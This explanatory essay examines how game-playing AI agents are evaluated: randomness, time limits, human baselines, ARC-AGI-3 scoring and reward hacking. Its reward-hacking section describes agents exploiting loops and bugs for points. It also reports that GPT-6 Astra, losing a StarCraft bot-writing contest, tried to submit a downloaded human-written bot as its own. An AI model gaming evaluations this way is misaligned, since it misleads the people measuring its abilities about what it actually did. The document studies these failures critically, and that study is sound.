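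### Can an agent train without randomness?

Adding randomness to the test doesn't settle whether an agent may train without it. This became a dispute in November 2018, when *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported an average score of over 400,000 in a game where the previous best average was 11,347.

In the first of its two phases, Go-Explore builds an archive of situations it has reached. It treats two situations as the same if their screens look alike when shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels. The program picks a situation from the archive, returns to it and then acts at random. If this leads to a new situation or a better route to a known one, the program saves the result.

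The program returns to an earlier situation by loading a saved emulator state, as a person might reload a saved game. On Montezuma's Revenge, it solved the first level 45 times faster this way than by replaying the moves from the start.

The first phase produces lists of button presses that are as fragile as the Brute's. In the second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best lists while the researchers add randomness to the game. The finished network plays from the screen and can't load saved states.

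Lehman and colleagues used random waiting at the start in their original test. Many readers wrote to them about the lack of stronger randomness, such as sticky actions, and they published two updates in December. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues later improved the method in *First return then explore* (2020) and also tested a version that doesn't load saved states. That version trains a network to play its way back to a chosen situation, so it can cope with randomness throughout training.

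These are the average scores on Montezuma's Revenge. In the last column, the first phase also used game-specific information, such as the player's position, room and keys:

| Version and rules | Shrunken screen only | With game-specific information |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, imitation and test with random waiting | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| The same networks, tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
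| 2018, imitation and test with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| 2020, imitation and test with sticky actions | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| 2020, playing its way back, tested with sticky actions | – | 97,728 |

The announcement gives the two scores in the second row in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.

Switching to sticky actions lowered the more informed 2018 network's score by 85%. Most of that loss came from a lack of practice with sticky actions, because repeating the imitation phase with them brought the average back up to 281,264. The network without game-specific information recovered almost completely.

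Lehman and colleagues defended their approach by pointing out that random waiting had been the standard test since at least 2015, and said they hadn't known that researchers were moving to sticky actions. They also argued more generally, from the benchmark's purpose, that if a finished robot reliably finds survivors after a disaster, it shouldn't matter that its early training had no randomness. Developers often train robots in simulators, which they can make fully predictable.

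Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), by contrast, use the same conditions for training and testing in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* because they consider this closer to realistic tasks. A robot learning in the real world can't return to a saved state from before it fell. Much of the difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge also comes from having to get back to distant rooms, and loading a saved state removes that difficulty during exploration.

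I think both kinds of test are reasonable, but their scores don't belong in the same ranking.

Go-Explore's networks still performed well under sticky actions, so they hadn't just memorised a sequence of button presses as the Brute had. But the earlier record holder, Random Network Distillation, faced randomness in training as well as in testing, and Lehman and colleagues accepted that it still held the record for that version of the task.

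The 2020 version that plays its way back used game-specific information and scored 97,728, about eight times the best earlier result that Ecoffet and colleagues counted. The version that loads saved states scored 1,731,645. Randomness can't explain the whole gap, because playing back to a distant room also uses up training frames, and the scores were still rising when training stopped.

By then, the Go-Explore team was also applying the stricter standard to other people's results. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded agents tested only with random waiting from their list of previous records. This ruled out Agent57, because it was tested under "easier, mostly deterministic conditions".

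### Lost lives and useless buttons

Many Atari games give the player several lives. Some researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, while others wait until the game is over. Tests usually cover the whole game, so the rule affects the score by changing what the agent learns.

Suppose a DQN agent playing Breakout can expect 20 more points if it hits the ball, and 15 from its remaining lives if it misses. If the episode continues after a miss, the mistake lowers its expected score by about 5 points. If the episode ends there, the program counts all later points as zero, so the drop is 20 points and the agent gets a much clearer signal to avoid missing.

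That signal can also be misleading. In a game with the same values, a risky move might win 10 points but lose a life. The move is worth about 25 points in total, more than the 20 from playing safe. An agent whose episodes end when it loses a life counts only the 10 points and learns to avoid the move. Machado and colleagues mention earlier work in which ending episodes this way made an agent perform worse. They recommend ending episodes only when the game ends, partly because the number of lives is game-specific information.

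Researchers also choose which actions to offer the agent. The Atari joystick has 18, but many of them do nothing new in a given game. In Phoenix, for example, pushing the stick left, up-left or down-left has the same effect, and the ALE can reduce the 18 actions to 8. An agent with the shorter list doesn't have to learn which actions are duplicates or waste time trying them during random exploration.

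The shorter list of actions can differ between versions of the same software. Toromanoff and colleagues cite a case where this caused trouble for someone trying to reproduce DQN's Breakout score. Offering all 18 actions avoids the problem, but the controls still differ from those of the original games. People played Breakout and Pong with a paddle controller that rotated smoothly, which the ALE replaces with separate left and right actions.

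The rules about lives and buttons can also interact. In Breakout and many other games, the player must press a particular button to start, and in some games must press it again to continue after losing a life. An agent that hasn't learned this can sit idle for a long time, filling its memory with useless experience. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that this gets worse when episodes continue after a lost life, and that the button is probably harder to find among 18 actions than among four.

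Castro found in 2025 that both settings can change DQN's score considerably. He trained the agent five times under each rule but published the results as charts without exact values, so it's hard to put a single number on either effect.

Most common libraries offer only the useful actions by default, but they disagree about lives:

| Software library | Ends the episode at a lost life by default? |
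|---|---|
| Dopamine | No |
| Gymnasium | No |
| CleanRL | Yes |
| Stable-Baselines3 | Yes |

Either rule is fine for comparing two agents, as long as both of them trained under it.

### Does a better player just need more time?

A time limit ends an episode even if the agent is still alive. Machado and colleagues stopped play after five minutes, or 18,000 game frames, while many later papers allowed 30 minutes. In most games the limit has little effect because the agent dies first. But in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent may never die, and its score is then roughly proportional to the time allowed. A 30-minute limit therefore gives about six times the score of a five-minute one.

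Toromanoff and colleagues reached that sixfold figure by reasoning rather than by measuring it in Atlantis. They did measure the effect of time limits across 58 games, using Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, which combines Rainbow with parts of IQN. Their scale runs from 0% for random play to 100% for the human world record, so the percentages are much lower than the usual human-normalised scores:

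| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% | 14.86% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% | 17.09% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% | 24.54% | 30.89% |

Removing the five-minute limit raised Rainbow's median by 20% and its mean by 65%. The mean rose more because a few games with very long episodes can pull it up. Rainbow-IQN scored higher than Rainbow under every limit, but its five-minute median was the same as Rainbow's 30-minute median, so comparing those two numbers would make the newer agent look no better.

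A time limit can also hide real differences between agents. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, several strong agents have almost identical published scores because they all survive for the full 30 minutes. A short test would also miss much of the difference in Asteroids, where Rainbow-IQN learned to survive indefinitely in all five runs and Rainbow never did.

Researchers sometimes misapply the time limit or don't report it. Toromanoff and colleagues think the best published score in Atlantis, 2,311,815 points for PPO, is almost certainly an error because it seemed impossible to reach within 30 minutes of play. The C51 team, whose method is one of those combined in Rainbow, made a similar mistake and later published a correction.

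Go-Explore's highest scores also depended on how long it could play. The software library OpenAI Gym stopped each episode after 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. Under that limit, the 2020 version averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play, which gave it about 31 times as long to score with no increase in skill.

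Toromanoff and colleagues would prefer no time limit, because people took hours to set many of the human records. But a bug in Battle Zone can leave the game running forever, with no reward even after 20 hours of random actions, so they ended an episode after five minutes without reward or after 100 hours in total. For games that an agent can play forever, they also capped the score at 200% of the human record when calculating the mean, so the mean still depends partly on a limit they chose.

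Long episodes can expose other bugs. In Asterix, the score counter returns to zero when it reaches a million, and the emulator reports this as a loss of a million points. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore finish with any score between zero and a million, and a weaker agent may score higher.

### Why did Rainbow's score fall?

Toromanoff and colleagues also retested Rainbow under rules close to those that Machado and colleagues recommend. They kept the 30-minute limit and the 200 million frames of training from the original paper. Measured against human records, the results were clearly lower:

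| | Original Rainbow | Retested Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.20% | 2.61% |
| Mean | 24.10% | 17.09% |
| Games above the human record | 2 | 1 |

The change of rules lowered Rainbow's median score by 1.59 percentage points, or 38%. That is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap Toromanoff and colleagues found between DQN and Rainbow, which adds several years of improvements to DQN, when both agents followed the same training rules. However, they measured that gap with a five-minute limit.

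This test changed several things at once. The retested Rainbow had to handle sticky actions, choose among all 18 actions and play on after losing a life. Toromanoff and colleagues also averaged the last 100 training episodes, whereas the original paper reported its best agent. Reporting the best agent biases the score upward, so some of the drop would probably have appeared even if the agent played equally well. They also wrote their own version of Rainbow, which stores new experience slightly differently.

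Most of the games had only one run, but the researchers trained each agent five times on 14 of the 61. The median across those 14 games varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. If the other games are similar, a drop of 1.59 points is too large to be luck. But the researchers didn't choose the 14 games at random. They chose mostly games where Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN differed, and left out the very easy and very hard ones.

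This retest changed other rules along with adding sticky actions, so it can't show by itself that sticky actions can lower scores substantially, although Ecoffet and colleagues cite it among their evidence for that. Machado and colleagues changed only the stickiness in their five-game test, and DQN's scores hardly moved. Rainbow may be more sensitive to sticky actions than DQN, or the other changes may have caused most of its drop.

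Separating the causes would take a lot of computing time. Training one agent on the full set of games takes about a year on a single graphics processor, even with one run per game. Comparing reporting methods requires no extra training, since researchers can calculate both kinds of score from the same runs. But testing every combination of the other three rules would require eight of these training sets, or about eight years.

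## Are agents with superhuman scores better than people?

Rainbow's median Atari score is about 200% on a scale where 100% is the human reference score that most papers use, and about 4% on a scale where 100% is the human world record. Papers that call an Atari agent superhuman usually use the first scale, so the claim depends on how well the reference human played.

### The person behind the 100%

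The usual human baseline comes from the 2015 DQN study, in which Mnih and colleagues compared their agent with one professional games tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The average score across those episodes became the human score. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, with the sound off, and could not pause the game or reload a saved position.

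These conditions were reasonably even, but two hours is a short time to learn a game. The "professional" tester tested games for a living but hadn't necessarily mastered these ones, and Toromanoff and colleagues call the result a "beginner" baseline. We also can't tell from one person's scores how much people differ.

The tester was much better at some games than at others. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the tester scored −4,336.9 and the best possible score is −3,272. The tester therefore covered 92% of the distance from random play to perfection, and a perfect run would earn a human-normalized score of only 108%, where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues mention the tester's strong Skiing score when they explain why Agent57 took so long to beat it. In Double Dunk, the tester barely beat random play. The human score is therefore much harder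 to beat in some of the 57 games than in others.

Researchers also use two different tables of human scores. In Alien, the dueling-network paper lists 7,127.7 points for the human, while the Double DQN paper lists 6,371.3 for a test that began partway through a game. An agent with 6,700 points would be below human level by the first table (94%) but above it by the second (105%). The second table suits agents that also start partway through a game. A researcher who applies it to ordinary episodes gets a different percentage for the same agent.

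### How far ahead are the world records?

Toromanoff and colleagues found the best human scores for 58 of their 61 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that registers video game records. On the usual scale, those records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%, compared with roughly 200% and 800% for Rainbow.

On a scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%, the same figures put the tester at about 2.3% in the median game. Rainbow-IQN, the strongest agent in that study, reached 3.1%. An agent can therefore beat the tester comfortably and still be near the bottom of the range of human play. Without a time limit, Rainbow-IQN beat the record in four games but stayed below 10% in most games.

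Some of the shortfall came from how these agents learn. Their training program caps each reward at 1, as DQN's does, so in Bowling a large reward for a series of strikes counts no more than knocking over a single pin. The agent learned to avoid strikes. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it lets the player fly for longer. A person knows that fuel is useful, but the agents didn't learn this and soon died.

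Later agents came much closer to the records:

| | Mean, tester = 100% | Median, tester = 100% | Median, record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | about 800% | about 200% | 4% |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 44% |
| LBC | 11,236% | 1,934% | 65% |
| World records | about 99,300% | about 4,400% | 100% |

LBC trains three players together and learns how to mix their choices. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Learnable Behavior Control* that it broke 24 human world records within a billion frames. Its median on the tester's scale is practically the same as Agent57's when both use their best scores from training, but LBC is about 21 percentage points ahead when measured against the records. The tester's scale doesn't show that difference because its median doesn't measure how close an agent is to the best human play.

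An agent can average more than 100% of the human records without beating most of them, because a few enormous scores can raise the mean. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, gives Agent57 a mean of 125.92% of the records. An agent that reached 5% of the record in nine games and 1,200% in a tenth would have nearly the same mean, 124.5%. Capping each game at 200% would reduce that to 24.5%.

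A doctoral dissertation by Lin (2025), *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, uses this cap. It reports that LBC averages 11,236% of the tester but only 76.67% of the records. The agent's own paper gives a slightly lower mean of 10,078% against the tester, and the reason for the difference is unclear. If the 24 broken records and the 76.67% describe the same version of LBC, its other 33 games can average no more than about 60% of the record. LBC beats the human record in some games but plays many others considerably worse than the best people.

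### Is a world record a fair opponent?

Toromanoff and colleagues chose records because researchers usually test game-playing programs against champions, as when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol at Go. Comparison with champions is the right way to test a claim that a program has surpassed the best people, but a record on a website differs from a match in several ways.

Players took hours to set many of these records, so Toromanoff and colleagues removed the usual time limit. But in a game where a good player can survive indefinitely, the record may reflect the player's stamina more than their skill.

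A record is also the best episode anyone has registered, out of a huge number of attempts by specialists, whereas agents' scores in the same study were averages over 100 episodes. Reporting the best score makes humans look stronger for the same statistical reason that it makes agents look stronger. A champion's average score would be a better match for an agent's average, but Twin Galaxies doesn't collect that. The agents also played with sticky actions, which human players don't face.

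Some human records may depend on exploits, which are flaws in a game that let players score points in ways its designers didn't intend. Lin counts "rare corner cases" as part of what separates world-class players from competent ones. Whether exploits should count depends on what the score is meant to show. Anyone who excludes them from the human record should also exclude them from the agent's score.

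Records can also rise, which would lower an agent's percentage even if its play stayed the same. Lin's dissertation reports a mean record of 123,000% on the usual scale, up from 99,300% in 2019. The two sets of records don't cover exactly the same games, so new records may explain only part of the increase.

For some questions, the usual baseline, the tester's score, is more useful. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that it may underestimate human ability, but they defend it as a measure of "reasonable performance". They wanted one method that could learn every game to a decent standard, and a modest human score is enough to reveal failures such as MuZero's in Venture.

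Neither reference reveals much about how quickly an agent learns. Fan argues that a superhuman agent should beat people on learning speed as well as on its final score. He points out that Agent57's training amounts to more years of play than the games have existed, so nobody can have practised that much.

Atari 100k comes closest to matching the tester's two hours of practice, and there BBF and MeanQ-BBF scored slightly below the human reference. The practice was still not fully equal because the tester already knew what a ladder, a ball or an enemy was.

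### A baseline drawn from the public

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to solve several of these problems at once. They tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, though ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number as 458. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game. They had one attempt, were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30.

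The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 actions, the baseline is 40, and an agent that needs 60 actions scores (40/60)², or 44%. When the number of finishers is even, the designers use the higher of the two middle counts.

ARC Prize originally took the baseline from the second-best player, which would make it 30 in this example and the agent's score 25%. It switched to the median because a lucky run could set the standard. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong one ruled out the lowest action count. The switch, together with a higher cap on each level's score, raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

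This design controls for several things that the Atari references do not:

- Practice: the games are new, and people play each one only once.
- Reaction speed: the game waits for each move, so fast reflexes bring no advantage.
- Information: people and models get the same brief instructions and list of available actions, and neither learns that this is an ARC test.
- Trial and error: every exploratory move counts, so trying everything until something works gives a low score.

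A longer session can't inflate the score either, because extra actions only lower it.

### What does the action count leave out?

The baseline doesn't account for people who fail. ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games shows 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, and the designers revised or dropped games that didn't meet this standard.

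Later levels also count for more. In bp35, which has nine levels, the last one makes up a fifth of the score, and its baseline comes from the two people who got that far.

A typical participant would therefore score well below 100%. ARC-AGI-3 limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so the published table is enough to calculate an upper limit on the average human score. The ten best attempts at each public game would average about 72% if they got full marks for every level they completed. The true average must be lower, because the table leaves out weaker attempts and many players needed more actions than the median.

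In a forum post, momom2 estimated from the paper's graphs that people average between 40% and 80%. momom2 also called the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to get a striking result. The criticism is fair if readers take 100% to be an average person's score. But the designers disclosed their selection rule, and a game that two untrained people can finish is still a reasonable test of whether a machine can do something people can.

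The 42% probably underestimates people's ability as well. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, far short of the limit. People earned $5 for each game they solved and had only 90 minutes to play, so they had a reason to abandon a hard game and try another. The designers excluded sessions in which participants rushed through games with little effort, but less extreme cases may remain.

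Action counts also don't measure thinking. A model can reason between moves without penalty, while a person has to think within the time limit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the human participants had no scratch pad or code interpreter. It reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. This shows that the model needed less experience of the game than a typical successful player, but not that it needed less thought or would beat the best people.

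Two players with the same action count may also have learned in different ways. Someone who keeps pushing an object could be experimenting, following a plan or sticking to a mistaken idea. To tell these apart, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. Half of the 144 successful human attempts included rough descriptions of a rule, such as an enemy that "follows" the player, without exact timing or distances. Such descriptions appeared in only 14% of 119 successful attempts by language models, whose notes could be as precise as a list of coordinates. People also explored more often without a specific theory to test. However, the researchers told people to describe their thoughts in detail, while the models' notes came from software built to help them play, so some of the difference may come from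 how each group reported its thinking.

Other recent benchmarks use different human baselines. According to *VISTA* (2026), the baseline for the AI GameStore benchmark comes from 106 people recruited online, with the median score taken for each game. For GameWorld, two computer science graduate students each tried all 170 tasks, with the same limit of 100 actions per task as the agents. *VISTA* uses the less experienced student as its reference for first-time players, so its human standard for GameWorld is a single person, like the 2015 standard for Atari.

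## When does an agent win points without playing the game well?

Comparing an agent's score with a person's assumes that both earned their points by doing what the game is about. Sometimes an agent finds an easier source of points. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means winning points by a route that does not achieve what the points were meant to measure. It takes three main forms:

- Loops: the agent collects the same small rewards over and over and stops making progress.
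- Bugs: the agent sets off a programming mistake inside the game that hands out points.
- Outside interference: the agent gains its advantage from outside the game, for example by changing which program plays.

### The boat that never finished its race

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when the company included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games. The team had assumed that a player's score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

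The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle and timed its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could earn by completing the course normally.

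If random play earns almost nothing in CoastRunners, the agent's human-normalised score is about 120%, which would look like slightly superhuman racing in a results table.

A boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race. Suppose a hypothetical course has 40 targets worth 100 points each and takes two minutes, so a boat that hits them all finishes with 4,000 points. If the three lagoon targets reappear every ten seconds, a circling boat earns 300 points per lap and passes the racing boat's score on its 14th lap, after 140 seconds. After five minutes it has 9,000 points. Sticky actions, which defeat memorised button sequences, would probably not have stopped the real boat from circling, because an agent that reacts to the screen can correct its steering.

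### A million points on the first level of Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player completes a level by hopping on every platform of a pyramid while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round of this method, their program made 798 copies of a network with small random changes to its 1.7 million weights, played one episode with each copy, and combined the changes from the best 50 to make the next network.

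One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to almost a million points before the episode's time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened.

They trained three agents on Q\*bert with their main settings, each for ten hours on 400 processors, and tested each final network in 30 episodes:

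| Training run | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,094 |

Only the best run's average is high enough to include million-point episodes. None of the three runs averaged above 8,000 at a checkpoint within the first two hours of training, so the agent found the bug later.

Even the network that had found the bug could not use it reliably. The 30 test episodes started with different numbers of idle moves, and the network scored low in 22 of them. If those 22 episodes earned about as much as the middle run, the other eight must have averaged about 940,000 points. The published average of 263,242 is therefore far from the agent's score in a typical episode.

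Chrabaszcz and colleagues also saw an agent use a loop in Q\*bert. When an enemy came close, the agent jumped off the pyramid and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the agent could keep repeating the trick. The game was working properly, with the enemy following the player as it normally does and its death earning the usual points.

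### A borrowed StarCraft bot

StarSkirmish is an online contest in which language models write programs, called bots, that play the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Each model has an hour to write a bot in C++, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026). The bot must play as the Protoss, one of the game's three sides, on one of three maps. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was competing against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot.

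Astra's own bot kept losing, and the French report *GPT-6 Astra d'OpenAI, frustré de perdre à StarCraft, décide de tricher* places these losses in the second-hardest tier of training opponents. Astra then downloaded Stardust, a bot Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and tried to use it in place of its own. Kai McPheeters, who created StarSkirmish, identified Stardust as the top-rated bot written by a person. He posted that he was "rolling back GPT-6 Astra's code so its not contaminated" and let the model continue.

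Someone watching only the matches might have noticed nothing wrong, because Stardust plays StarCraft very well. But the points would have measured Nielsen's programming rather than Astra's.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports a debate about whether the model cheated or found an unexpected solution when it tried to replace its own bot with Stardust, a human-written one. StarSkirmish compares models by the bots they write, and Kicevski points out in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (2026) that the task was to build a bot, not to import a finished one. Downloading Stardust would be sensible if the only goal were to win matches, since programmers reuse other people's code all the time.

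Restoring the earlier code removes Stardust from the contest, but Astra could still have copied some of its tactics if it had read Stardust's code and kept notes. Kotzer reports that a few hours after the rollback, McPheeters said the model could now beat top-tier bots. Two days later, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), he asked whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000" and answered that it could not. The two posts are hard to reconcile without knowing which opponents each referred to, and they don't show whether the download had any lasting effect.

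An agent can also interfere with the opponent, the rules or the recorded score from outside the game. An agent trained only to press joystick buttons has few ways to do this, but a language model that can write code and use the internet has more, depending on what its harness allows. Organisers can restrict that access and log what the model does outside the game.

### Why do points and purpose come apart?

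Points are often a substitute for something harder to measure. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route. This works well for people because almost all of them want to finish the race anyway, but an agent trained only on the score is not trained to finish.

Rewards along the way also make a game easier to learn. Without them, an agent may have to play for a long time before it discovers what it did right, as Agent57 did in Skiing. Researchers call adding such rewards "reward shaping", and DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain the risk. The added rewards can change which strategy is best, unless they are "potential-based".

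A potential-based reward gives every situation s a value Φ(s), such as the percentage of the course completed. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With the discount γ set to 1 for simplicity, a boat that moves from 30% of the course to 32%, then to 35% and back to 30%, receives 2, 3 and −5 points. These add up to zero, so going in circles earns nothing. CoastRunners, by contrast, awards points every time the boat hits a target and never takes them back.

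Researchers who use an existing game usually can't redesign its scoring. They also can't assume that a scoring system which has worked so far will keep working, because stronger agents may find strategies that nobody had considered. Continuing the invented example, with the circling boat 20% ahead:

| Way of playing | Points | Finishes the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting at random | 300 | No |
| Racing to the end | 4,000 | Yes |
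| Circling in the lagoon | 4,800 | No |

Between a player that drifts and one that races, the player with more points is also the one that finishes the race. But a third player that discovers the lagoon outscores both without ever finishing.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls two measures of success unhackable if no switch from one way of playing to another raises the first measure while lowering the second. In any finite set of ways to play, some pairs of different measures have this property. If agents may use every possible random mixture of moves, a pair has it only if the two measures rank all ways of playing identically or one measure gives them all the same score. A benchmark's points can therefore rank the tested agents correctly and still rank a new agent incorrectly.

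The same thing happens outside games. In one of the paper's examples, universities reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

### Why the average score can't reveal an exploit

Averaging over more episodes or training runs doesn't show how the agent earned its points. If the agent exploits the same lagoon in every run, the average score will still be correct and its confidence interval narrow.

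A large spread in scores between episodes is sometimes a clue that an agent is winning points without playing well. The best Q\*bert run had a standard deviation much larger than its average, which suggests that a few episodes differed greatly from the rest. But scores can also vary for ordinary reasons. In Breakout, the best network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, because it dug a tunnel through the wall in some episodes and quickly lost in others.

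A high average can't settle the matter either, since real improvements also raise it. Someone has to look at what the agent did.

### Does finding an exploit count as skill?

Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, prize glitches that let them skip parts of a game. They may spend years looking for one and practising the precise movements it needs. An earlier AI agent also used glitches to improve its times in Sonic the Hedgehog, according to Kicevski. If people get credit for this, it seems unfair to deny it to an agent whose only instruction was to earn points.

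Exploits can also be hard to find. The Q\*bert bug turned up in one of three long training runs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues count finding it among their method's achievements because it led to scores that nobody had reached before. The discovery is interesting evidence that evolution strategies explore differently from other learning methods.

But we learn very little from the discovery about how well the agent plays Q\*bert. The network earned its million points without reaching the second level, so its score can't show whether it could handle the harder levels. Fixing the bug would remove the points without making the agent any worse at moving around the pyramid. And since the method keeps whatever scores well, one lucky discovery doesn't show that it would find bugs in other games.

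Speedrunners sensibly keep separate rankings for runs with and without glitches. Researchers could do the same, and an exploit would then be a legitimate result in the ranking that allows glitches. Putting both kinds of score in one column is harder to defend, because 263,242 points from a bug can outweigh the ordinary progress of every other agent in the table.

When the boundary is not obvious, it helps to ask whether the agent gets closer to the game's goal as its points rise. DQN's tunnel in Breakout lets the ball score points with little further effort, but it also clears the wall, which is the aim of the game. The boat's circles bring it no closer to the finish. The Q\*bert agent that lures enemies to their deaths breaks no rule, but it is more like the boat because it gives up on completing the level.

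### Watching replays and measuring progress

The easiest test is to watch the agent play. A few seconds of video would show that the CoastRunners boat is going in circles, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the tricks in Q\*bert by watching recordings. They also noticed that their Seaquest agents dived to the sea floor, fired left and right and soon ran out of oxygen. In Alien, an agent learned to pick up an item that made it invincible and then wait where new enemies appeared, but it couldn't tell when the protection ended.

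A small sample of replays can miss an exploit that works only occasionally. The Q\*bert bug appeared in 8 of 30 episodes, so someone watching five random episodes would have about a 21% chance of missing it. With ten episodes, the chance falls to about 4%. An exploit that appears in 1% of episodes would take about 300 replays to catch with 95% certainty. It makes sense to look for bugs in the highest-scoring episodes first, although they are a bad estimate of how an agent usually plays.

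Researchers can also record progress separately from points, such as the share of the course completed in a racing game or the number of levels completed in Q\*bert. An agent with almost a million points and one completed level would then be easy to spot. ARC-AGI-3 bases its score on completed levels, so an agent can't earn anything by repeating actions within a level.

Progress measures work best if the agent doesn't train on them. Once they become part of the reward, the agent may find ways to raise them without playing well, just as it did with points.

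OpenAI suggested several ways to prevent the problem during training. An agent could learn from recordings of people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's episodes, and a little of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Or the agent could learn from many similar games what players are usually trying to do. OpenAI noted that this last approach might also fail, because if driving off the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, the agent might wrongly assume that it is harmless somewhere more dangerous.

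None of these checks would catch the borrowed StarCraft bot, because it would make real progress in every match. The organisers would have to inspect the code.

### What happens when researchers change the game?

Some agents play well in every recording but depend on a cue that only happens to work. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. The agent still wins at Pong, so this isn't reward hacking, but its score could lead people to think it has learned to track a ball.

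In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) show that maps of the parts of the screen that influence the agent's decisions highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes the agent look as if it understands the game. The maps show that the opponent influences the agent's decisions but not how the agent uses it, so they can't establish whether the agent understands the game.

HackAtari tests this by changing the games. Atari's original source code isn't publicly available, so the software overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, one of these values controls the height of the opponent's paddle. In the "lazy enemy" version, HackAtari overwrites this value to hold the opponent still after it returns the ball. The ball behaves as before, but the opponent's position no longer shows where the ball is.

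The first release contained 50 variations of 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on the original games. They then tested these agents on the altered ones without further training. They also trained new agents on the altered games and asked at least three people to play both versions:

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
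|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Frostbite, ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
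| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

PPO's average fell in every game, while the human average rose in every game except Boxing. Pong gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. The agent went from winning comfortably to losing badly when only the opponent's behaviour changed, although agents trained on the altered version won easily.

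#### People and agents on simplified games

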